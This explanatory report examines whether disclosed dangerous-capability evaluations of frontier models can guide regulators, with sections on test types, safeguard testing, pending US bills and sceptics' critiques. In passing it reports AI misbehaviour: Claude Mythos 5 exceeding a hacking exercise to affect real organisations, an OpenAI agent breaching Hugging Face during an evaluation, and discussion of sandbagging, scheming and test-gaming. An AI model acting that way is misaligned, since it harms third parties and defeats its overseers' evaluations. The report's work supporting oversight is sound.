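# Whether disclosed dangerous-capability evaluation results can guide regulator action

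## What developers report about dangerous capabilities and what a government could do with it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers of the most capable models run these tests before they release a model. The tests usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and, more recently, the automation of AI research. Developers publish the results in a system card, a document released with the model that also describes its safeguards and the company's judgment of the risk. The company bases that judgment on its safety framework, a written policy that links levels of ability, called capability thresholds, to the protections the company promises once a model reaches them.

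Developers began reporting on dangerous capabilities voluntarily. Laws in California and the European Union now require parts of this reporting, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Government bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom also test some models themselves by agreement with the developers. Officials therefore receive, or can read, a good deal about what the strongest models can do. People who follow the subject disagree about how officials can use this information. Some think that a bad enough result justifies restrictions. Others consider the tests too unreliable to support any decision. A third group would use them mainly to prepare defences and to ask the companies better questions.

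### A result from a current system card

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable public model, and a lighter version, GPT-6.2 Sol. One of OpenAI's internal tests used security flaws in the Chrome browser and V8, its JavaScript engine, that had become public between June and August 2026. To succeed, the model had to use a flaw to run an attacker's own instructions on the victim's machine ("arbitrary code execution"). According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%, against 31.5% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI concluded that both new models reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

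The task concerns flaws that were already public, so the score is evidence about attacks on people who are slow to update their software, and much weaker evidence about finding flaws that nobody knows of. The step from one model to the next was 22 percentage points. No formula produces the verdict from these results. People at OpenAI weigh the scores and then decide, so the relevant chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is fairly titled "Evaluations used to inform the assessment of Critical cybersecurity capabilities".

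The security firm Irregular also tested Astra, which found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw would have let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. But no model managed to attack a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. Officials might overestimate Astra's abilities if they read only the word "Critical", or underestimate them if they read only about the 15 failures.

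Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and their system card reaches a reassuring conclusion from a different kind of evidence. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which it explained in its *System Card* (2026) for the preceding models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 capabilities if it could substitute for the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was above CB-1 and below CB-2.

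Anthropic had teams work with Mythos 5.2 on demanding research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces the main findings. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released in September. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in the rare-earth scenario. But no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work. Anthropic again judged the model to be below CB-2.

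That verdict seems reasonable on the evidence, and thezvi agreed with it, but he complained that nobody outside the company knows what higher number would have reversed it. If 16 hours is two working days, the graders' estimate amounts to a speed-up of about seven times, which sounds alarming, while a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 sounds harmless. Anthropic has to use its judgment to weigh one against the other.

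Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). It judges its models against "critical capability levels" in its own Frontier Safety Framework. "Critical" means something different at OpenAI, where it names the upper of two tiers. The three companies' terms share no common scale, a problem with its own literature.

### How developers test for dangerous abilities

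Most tests in system cards are question sets, tasks that a model carries out as an agent, uplift trials or probing by experts. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports all four for biological weapons, with knowledge questions, longer virology tasks, trials with human participants and sessions with specialists.

Question sets are the cheapest kind of evaluation to run. The developer asks each model the same questions and counts correct answers, so models are easy to compare. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights a recent and unusual example from OpenAI's card, called Bio-Probe. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model reads the context of an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Because the results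 are private, a model cannot have memorised them in training, which is a persistent worry with published questions. With only 21 results, though, a few lucky or unlucky estimates can change the score considerably. A model that answers questions about laboratory work well may also give poor guidance to someone doing that work.

In an agent task, the model gets tools, a computer and a goal, and the grader checks whether it reached the goal. OpenAI's Chrome test and Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark are both agent tasks. In CVE Rediscovery, the model looks for 1,829 vulnerabilities that other people have already published (CVE is the public catalogue of software flaws). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the result as 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 and 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. The gap is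 8.3 percentage points, or a relative increase of 10.2%, which is the figure in the coverage. It is also a fall in missed vulnerabilities from about 340 to about 190, close to half. All of these descriptions are accurate, but the one a summary uses will affect how worried its reader is.

Agent tasks resemble real misuse more closely than questions do, though usually in a simplified setting. Sequitur Research, an outside group, tested how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, but the laboratory was simulated and the three organisms were benign stand-ins. Agent tasks also become less informative once a model solves nearly all of them, because a better model cannot score much higher. According to thezvi's reading of the Mythos 5.2 card, this has essentially happened to ExploitBench, one of Anthropic's cyber benchmarks.

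An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task by comparing a group that has the model with a control group that doesn't. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic recruited participants through two contractors, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Of the seven developers that the institute compared in July 2025, only Anthropic had run such a trial.

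This design comes closest to measuring how much the model helps a person with bad intentions, which is what officials care about. Its weakness is its small sample. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of *s*, then with nine people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of *s* × √(1/9 + 1/9), or about 0.47*s*. By the conventional test, the difference is statistically significant only if it is roughly twice that, or nearly a full standard deviation. A trial this small could therefore miss a moderate benefit from the model. Also, a person who can draft a plan may not be able to carry it out.

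In expert probing, often called red-teaming, specialists work with the model for hours or days and then give their opinion of it. Officials mostly learn the reasons behind that opinion, including where the model helped, where it misled a competent person, and which mistakes a novice would have missed, but another panel might judge differently. Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2 combines this method with an uplift trial. People worked with the model as in a trial, but the estimate that the task would take 15 working days without it came from the graders' judgment, not a control group.

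Developers rarely base a verdict on one kind of test. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* explains, in its discussion of Mythos 5.1, that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people who have basic training, so its tests now address whether a model can replace or substantially speed up expert researchers. Question sets are of little use for that, and the verdict depends more on human-run exercises.

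### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

Capability tests measure what a model can do, while safeguard tests measure whether the protections around it stop misuse. Developers normally switch the protections off for a capability test, because the model's refusals would hide its abilities. Safeguard testers leave the protections on, or remove them one layer at a time, and try to get past those that remain.

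Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, whereas organisations have to apply for Mythos. On Fable, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research, and an older model answers instead. A capability score for Mythos 5.2 therefore also applies to Fable 5.2, but the danger of public access to Fable depends on how well the classifiers work.

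SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the capabilities and safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and described the work in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received one variant with no biological safeguards, one in which OpenAI had disabled only the outer classifiers and left the model's trained refusals in place, and others with full production safeguards. SecureBio found the model highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step upward. The important finding was that an early variant without the outer classifiers rarely refused on a benchmark of requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with production safeguards had refused throughout.

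An official who saw only the capability half would have learned that little had changed since the last model, but would have missed a specific fault and its repair, which were in the half about safeguards. A company can also report excellent safeguards on a model whose abilities have jumped, in which case safety depends on nobody finding a way around them.

Safeguards on the public product also do not cover every use of a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. A safeguard test on the public version would not have found it.

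### Which document reaches which authority

System cards are public, so any official can read them. Anthropic also publishes condensed summaries for each model on its transparency pages, and the most recent covers Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026). Its longer *Risk Report* (2026), published periodically, presents the company's argument about risk across several models, including some it has not released. What a company must hand over, and to whom, depends on the jurisdiction.

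California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state's Office of Emergency Services directly receives summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their own models, as well as reports of critical safety incidents.

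New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar. It will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The Attorney General enforces the act and has set up a dedicated unit to do so, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest. Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

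The EU AI Act gives officials more information. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. A provider that signs the accompanying Code of Practice also sends the AI Office its safety framework and a Model Report on each such model, with evaluation results and the reasoning behind the release. The provider need not publish the full report.

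Testing agreements in the United States and the United Kingdom are voluntary. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce, tests models under agreements like those OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work and shares its findings with the developer. Both bodies get results first-hand, sometimes including results nobody was looking for. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the model's cyber safeguards disabled and internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its own report in August 2026, but it has no power to order a company to do anything.

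A finding can reach a government through a financial filing. The day after the release of Mythos 5.2, thezvi noted, Anthropic updated its S-1, the filing that a company makes with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. The company disclosed that it had determined that its threshold for AI research and development was met, based on what it expected from future models. Investors' lawyers had a reason to want that disclosure, but the agency that received it has no authority over AI safety.

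### What a government could do in response

Governments can do more than approve or forbid a model. The table lists six responses in rough order of severity, with the information each would require.

| Response | What it involves | What officials would need to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Leave the matter to the developer | That the result is within what existing safeguards can handle |
| Ask questions | Request test methods, raw results or further tests | That something in the report is unclear, odd or missing |
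| Warn and prepare defenders | Alert software makers, hospitals, banks or DNA-synthesis firms | Which kind of attack has become easier, and for whom |
| Demand safeguards | Require particular protections as a condition of continued use | How well the present safeguards hold |
| Restrict access | Limit the model to certain users or countries | Who could misuse it, and whether a smaller circle of users removes the danger |
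| Block release | Keep the model off the market | That severe harm is likely enough, and that no milder step would prevent it |

Officials may lack the legal power to take some of these actions. The European Commission can request information, run its own evaluations, and restrict or withdraw a model. California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from a developer that fails to meet its disclosure duties, but SB 53 does not require approval before release. The US federal government has used export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after an export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Governments need hardly any legal power to warn defenders, and some of this work happens without them. Mozilla, for example, has worked with Anthropic during 2026 to find and fix flaws in Firefox with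 successive Claude models.

A reported result is useful to a government if it is decision-relevant, meaning that a different result would have led the government to act differently. An accurate, carefully measured score can still fail this test if officials would have done the same thing without it.

In an invented example, an official thinks there is a 1% chance that a new model could give serious help to an attacker. A test then returns a result that is four times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to 4 to 99, a probability of just under 4%. An action is worth taking when this probability, multiplied by the harm the action would prevent if the model is dangerous, exceeds the burden of acting. Each response therefore has its own break-even probability, equal to its burden divided by the harm it would prevent. If the break-even probability is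 10% for blocking release, 2% for warning hospitals and 0.1% for sending a letter with questions, the result changes only the decision about warning hospitals. The official should now warn them but still not block release, and should have sent the letter even before the test.

Whether a result can guide a decision therefore depends partly on the official's powers and how that official sees the downsides of each action. A finding that could lead the European Commission to act may be of no use to a state agency that only receives incident reports.

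SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra meets the standard for a company, if not for a government. SecureBio found that one variant rarely refused, and OpenAI replaced that variant. OpenAI would have had no such reason to replace it if it had refused properly. OpenAI also acted on its cyber results by tightening its default restrictions on risky requests, accepting that the new models would be less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. It is harder to say what any government would have done differently if Astra had scored 31.5% on the Chrome test instead of 53.5%, or if a team working with Mythos 5.2 had reached 5 out of 10 for feasibility.

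## The case for acting on reported results

Some people think a government should decide how it would respond to a score before it sees one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took this position in an outline for legislation on 30 November 2026. According to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026), he proposed independent tests, safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models further, and government power to block unsafe models. Critics of the companies want something similar. In a September letter to US Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and other advocacy groups called for the government to set binding safety standards itself and require independent audits.

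### Why a result could be enough

The case depends on dangerous abilities appearing before the harm they make possible. A developer tests a model before release, while a criminal has to wait for the release, learn to use the model and choose a target. OpenAI could have learned that GPT-6.2 Astra was able to turn recent Chrome flaws into working attacks before the public could ask it to. A government that received the same result on the same day could have required protections or alerted browser makers before the release.

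This argument works well for misuse but less well for harm that models cause by their own actions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so the harm came during the test. Supporters of triggers can reply that the checkpoint should come earlier, with a contained test before the company uses the model internally.

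The tests also have to detect the ability, but a regulator that acts only on high scores needs less from a test than one that relies on low scores. A model that takes over a browser in more than half of its attempts can take over that browser, whatever the disputes about methods. A low score is harder to interpret, because a test can miss an ability that the model has. A high score still doesn't by itself show that the model could do the same in the real world. Irregular found, for instance, that no model successfully attacked a fully protected target, so a regulator would need to know how many real targets are less protected.

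The last argument for a rule is that legislators can choose the response before a result arrives. Without a rule, officials would only begin deciding what to do once the result came in. By then the developer would have paid for the training and set a release date, and it could argue that the test was unrepresentative or that a competitor was about to release something similar. If legislators choose the response a year earlier, nobody knows which company will reach the threshold first, so companies have less reason to fight over where it is set. Developers can also build the required protections while they train the model. Officials only have to check the score, because legislators have already calculated the break-even probabilities.

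### If-then rules and the safety margin

The companies' safety frameworks already have this structure, which people in the field call an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a stated ability, then the company will apply stated protections. Anthropic's approach to biological and chemical weapons shows the steps:

1. **Threat.** Someone with a basic technical background makes a known weapon.
2. **Threshold.** A model could meaningfully help that person do it (Anthropic's CB-1).
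3. **Test.** Question sets, uplift trials and expert sessions show how near the model is to the threshold.
4. **Safeguard.** Once the model is over the threshold, the company must have protections in place, such as Fable's classifiers for biology.

The order matters because a threshold is only a score unless it is based on a threat, and a test has no consequence without a threshold. Companies write their own versions of this structure, with different thresholds, and can rewrite them. A law could keep the structure but let the government choose the threshold and enforce the safeguard. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat sponsoring one of the bills discussed below, wants a law "so Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise", according to a release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

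If the threshold sits exactly at the dangerous level, the response comes too late. Developers test at intervals, protections take time to build, and a test may understate what the model can do. The usual remedy is a safety margin, which means placing a warning line below the dangerous level so that the response starts early. The margin should cover the largest rise in ability that is likely before the next test, plus an allowance for whatever the test missed:

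warning line = danger line − (likely rise before the next test + allowance for missed ability)

The 22-point rise on OpenAI's Chrome test gives an idea of how far below the danger line the warning line should be. Suppose a regulator considered 70% on this test dangerous and put the warning line at 60%. GPT-6.2 Astra, at 53.5%, would be below both. If its successor improved by the same amount, it would score 75.5% and cross both lines at once, without warning. A warning line at 40% would leave a margin of 30 points, with 22 to allow for one new model and 8 for ability the test missed. GPT-6.2 Astra would then have crossed the warning line one generation before its successor crossed the danger line.

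The drawback of wider margins is that they restrict models that are not yet dangerous. If the regulator wanted two generations of notice, the warning line would fall to 18%, and GPT-6 Astra, at 31.5%, would already have been above it.

### A rule a regulator could write

Here is how a rule about cyberattacks might look. The scores are invented, but the 30 days and the computing threshold come from pending bills. The threshold is from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

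1. Before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the developer gives a government agency access to it for 30 days.
2. The agency chooses 200 tasks based on software flaws that became public in the past six months and keeps its choice secret. It runs the model with its safeguards off and with the best tools the developer has.
3. If the agency cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, that the model's true success rate is 40% or more, the developer must pass a safeguard test before public release. Only approved security professionals may use the unprotected version. The agency also alerts the makers of the affected software.
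4. If the agency cannot rule out a true rate of 70% or more, the developer may not release the model until the agency has approved its safeguards in writing.
5. If the agency misses its deadline, the developer may release the model under the conditions in point 3.

Suppose a model solves 69 of the 200 tasks, or 34.5%. The standard error is √(0.345 × 0.655 / 200), about 3.4 percentage points. The upper end of the one-sided 95% interval is 1.645 standard errors above the score, just over 40%, so the model crosses the warning line. With 68 successes, it would stay just below the line. The rule counts uncertainty against the developer. A developer that thinks this is unfair could pay for a larger test. With 1,000 tasks, the score needed to trigger the rule would rise to about 37.5%.

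If the agency had gotten OpenAI's scores on the Chrome test, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol would both have fallen between the two lines, and officials would have required a safeguard test and alerted browser makers. At GPT-6 Astra's 31.5%, they would have done neither, so the score would have changed what they did.

The agency would first have to build the test. In its comments on OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026) objected that several of the main requirements, including evaluations for severe risks, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Cyberattacks are easier to test because a grader can see whether the attack worked. Nobody can let a model help make a biological weapon to find out whether the weapon works, so a rule for biology would have to rest on stand-in tasks and graders' opinions.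 It would be hard to attach a number like 40% to those.

### Whether developers would test to the line

Critics of fixed triggers worry that developers would adjust their testing to stay below the threshold. A company that knows a score of 40% brings restrictions has a reason to stop looking for better prompts once the model reaches 33%. It could also repeat the test until the model gets a low score by chance, or train the model to do badly on that kind of task.

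If a company stays under the line by really making its model worse at attacking browsers, the rule has worked. It is a problem if the model's score falls but its ability doesn't.

Repeated testing is the easiest of these tricks to measure. A model with a true success rate of exactly 40% will solve 68 or fewer of the 200 tasks about 5% of the time. If its developer could run the test five times with fresh tasks and report only the lowest score, the chance of reporting 68 or fewer would rise to about 22%. The regulator can prevent this by running the test itself and counting every attempt. Keeping the tasks secret also makes it harder to train a model specifically to fail them.

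Weak elicitation, a half-hearted effort to draw out the model's full ability, is harder to stop. The developer knows its model best, and a government tester with 30 days may not find the prompts or tools that would raise the score. The allowance for missed ability covers some of this, but only if the regulator has guessed its size well. Still, a developer has an incentive to make its model look safer whenever results have consequences, including when officials decide case by case. A fixed threshold adds to the problem mainly because the developer then knows exactly how low its score must be. So the objection is strongest against rules that let developers grade themselves, which the bills now before Congress mostly avoid.

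### The bills before Congress

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, followed with the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a notice carried by Targeted News Service. Jacobs is preparing the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and a discussion draft came out in early December. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and has since revised it.

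Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the last three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table adds the American AI Security Act, and the FRONTIER row gives the July grounds for stopping a model.

| Bill | Who tests | What would stop a release | What would let it go ahead |
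|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The developer has not carried out the NSA's recommendations | The developer carries them out, or the NSA misses its deadline |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator withholds approval | The regulator approves the model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The model falls short of government standards, or the Commerce Secretary considers it unacceptably dangerous | The model meets the standards and the Secretary does not object |
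| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The Secretary does not step in |

The American AI Security Act has the clearest timetable. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would give the NSA access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to check for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If it did not finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway. An agency with too few staff would let some models through without a verdict, and developers would have little reason to speed up a slow review. Under the MONITOR Act, a slow regulator would instead hold back harmless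 models, unless the law also gave it a deadline. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, although the president's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides only for voluntary access and rules out mandatory licensing.

None of the published summaries gives a score that would stop a release. The sponsors accept that models should be tested before release and that the government should be able to act on the results, but they leave officials to decide which results would block a release. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to an if-then rule, because the government would write standards that models must meet, and those standards could contain numbers. Its draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, which would make a safety margin much easier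 to set. If a model could gain no more than 10 points between tests, a regulator would not need to allow for a gain of 22.

The FRONTIER Act of July left regulators little room to act early. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model that had just crossed a warning threshold would probably not qualify as an imminent risk of that size. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, asked for more ways to make companies fix known gaps early. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong,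 makes a similar criticism. It notes that three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in the bill require no harm, so the government would receive a lot of information but could act only on large events.

The sponsors also disagree about who should run the tests. Gottheimer argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Fathom prefers competing licensed verifiers that lose their licences if their work is poor. Competition could improve methods, but if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, it could also favour those that find the fewest problems.

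Under two other bills, a test result would not by itself trigger intervention. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. But the incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast notes, so an alarming test result would not count. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department would set capability thresholds to decide which models the law covers. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have seven days to report discoveries such as an ability to attack critical infrastructure, and Commerce would tell congressional leaders about the most serious within 48 hours. Officials would still have to decide what to do about them.

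Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), they will probably struggle to pass AI legislation, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take effect only 18 months later. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after passage, but for those 18 months would have to judge whether a model was too dangerous without a government standard.

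## The case that reported results cannot support a decision

The argument for triggers relies on high scores, which are hard to explain away. But most of what developers tell governments is that they tested a model, found too little of the dangerous ability to worry about, and released it. Sceptics start by doubting these negative results, and some go on to doubt the alarming ones too.

The main sceptics want quite different policies. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, who wrote two papers on the subject in late 2024 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, want regulators to be much stricter with developers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think regulators pay too much attention to models and too little to everything around them. Their arguments still fit together into a single case:

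1. A negative result is evidence of safety only if the testers considered every serious route to harm, chose tasks that any dangerous model would pass, and drew out the model's full ability.
2. Nobody can show all of this for today's strongest models, and still less for models that nobody has trained yet.
3. A correct measurement of the model would still leave out the attacker's skill and money and the victim's defences, on which the amount of harm depends.
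4. The company that chose the tests, the effort and the wording gains from the way officials read the outcome.
5. A different result would therefore often reflect different testing choices, not a different level of danger, and officials should not act differently because of it.

The conclusion covers every result, but points 1 and 2 concern only the reassuring ones, so sceptics must rely heavily on points 3 and 4 to reach it.

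### What has to be true before "not found" means "safe"

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) name three assumptions behind tests of an existing model. They judge each one separately for misuse by people and for harm the model causes by acting on its own.

Testers must have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm. For misuse, they have to think of whatever attackers would. Barnett and Thiergart consider this possible with the help of specialists, though hard when the attacker is a state. An autonomous system might think of a way to cause harm that no human had considered.

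The test tasks must also be good stand-ins for the dangerous ones. Failure on a test task is reassuring only if a model must be able to do that task before it can do the dangerous one. A model that fails OpenAI's Chrome test might still help someone break into a company by writing a convincing email to its accounts department. Failure on a hard test shows little, even though success would be alarming, so easy tasks provide better evidence of safety. Anthropic once defended some of its hacking challenges on these grounds, arguing that a model without such basic skills was unlikely to help an expert (quoted in Stein-Perlman, 2025, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*).

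The last assumption is that testers can draw out enough of the model's abilities. For misuse, they only need to get more out of the model than attackers could. They might manage this if they can retrain the model and switch off its refusals while the public gets a monitored version. For autonomous systems, they would have to come close to the model's true limit, and Barnett and Thiergart see no way to show that they have. A model might also do badly on purpose. Retraining can bring out a hidden skill when there are examples to train on, but there are no examples of attacks that nobody has discovered.

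So all three assumptions might hold in principle for misuse, but none can currently be shown to hold for autonomous systems. Even for misuse, practice may fall short. A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), says it is extremely likely that current tests miss important threats or understate what models can do.

Developers also use tests of today's model to argue that it is safe to train the next one, because they expect a lesser "precursor" ability to appear first and serve as a warning. This argument requires seven assumptions.

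| What a forecast assumes | Barnett and Thiergart's judgment in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Testers have thought of the ways the next models could cause harm | May become possible for misuse, but not yet; not feasible for autonomous systems |
| The stand-in tasks measure the precursor abilities | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| A model must gain the precursors before the dangerous abilities | Nobody can rigorously show this |
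| Testers draw out the precursors fully | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| Enough extra computing separates the precursors from the danger for a test to catch them | Nobody can predict the size of the gap, or show that there is one |
| Testers track everything that raises ability, including data and algorithms | Possibly feasible, especially if developers have to report honestly |
| The resulting forecasts are accurate | No track record exists |

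The warning line in the invented rule for cyberattacks depends on several of these rows because it assumes the next rise in ability will be no larger than the last. If one change in training can produce the precursor and the dangerous ability together, a model could cross both lines at once, however carefully the regulator set them.

A sudden jump in capability is less serious for misuse than for autonomy, because a good test before release could still catch it and the developer could withhold the model. With autonomy, the damage may come before release, as it did at Hugging Face.

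This argument rules out using results as proof of safety, but not their other uses. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model that succeeds at a task can do at least that much, and that protections must at least cover that capability. They also want "red lines" that stop development when a test triggers them, set lower than they would be if tests were reliable. They propose to regulators that developers publish and justify their assumptions, and that outside experts review the justifications. Development would stop if the tests revealed danger or if the justifications were inadequate.

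For high-risk systems, they would require a very high probability that the assumptions hold. They say nobody can currently meet that standard for autonomous systems. A regulator that applied it strictly would have to halt a high-risk system whatever its scores, so the scores could not affect its decision until someone had justified the assumptions. The best reply is that a government rarely needs proof before it acts or declines to act. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that assessors set the required evidence according to how severe an error would be, whether it would be reversible, and what alternatives exist. As with the break-even probabilities, weak evidence could then justify a letter to the developer but not dropping safeguards against a biological weapon.

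### What developers and reviewers have answered since 2024

Developers have made the most progress on elicitation for misuse. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make OpenAI's gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before the company released the model's weights, which let anyone run and retrain it. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing, and on hacking challenges. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" threshold in both areas. This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

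This is much closer than an ordinary test to what a determined attacker would do. But the comparison is only reliable if OpenAI assessed o3 correctly. Two months earlier, Stein-Perlman had pointed out that o3 matched or beat human experts on most of OpenAI's biology tests, and that OpenAI had not explained why it still considered the model below the threshold. Attackers can also keep working on a released model for years, with methods that OpenAI's researchers did not have.

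Statisticians can now say more precisely when a negative result is informative. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a model that produces harmful output at some rate with one that does so half as often. If the worse model's rate is 1 in 100, a clean result on 520 independent prompts cuts the odds that the tested model is the worse one by a factor of about 14. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the same result cuts the odds by only about a quarter. A clean result is therefore decent evidence about common failures but very poor evidence about rare ones. For uplift trials, which are often too small to detect a moderate benefit, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter.

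There has been much less progress on autonomy. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a model must have expert human-level stealth and understand its own situation to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Tests on stand-in tasks then showed that Gemini lacked these abilities. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

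The reviewers found the premise about stealth poorly supported. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024, and a bad code release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. In both cases a single accepted change was enough to cause the damage. These examples count against the premise even though DeepMind could reply that they were accidents and that its argument concerned deliberate harm, because a model with access to a similar channel would only have to stay hidden until one change went through. The reviewers also could not tell whether Google had used the safety case in its decision to deploy the model.

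DeepMind stated its assumptions clearly enough for outsiders to challenge them, but it has not provided the justification that Barnett and Thiergart also asked for.

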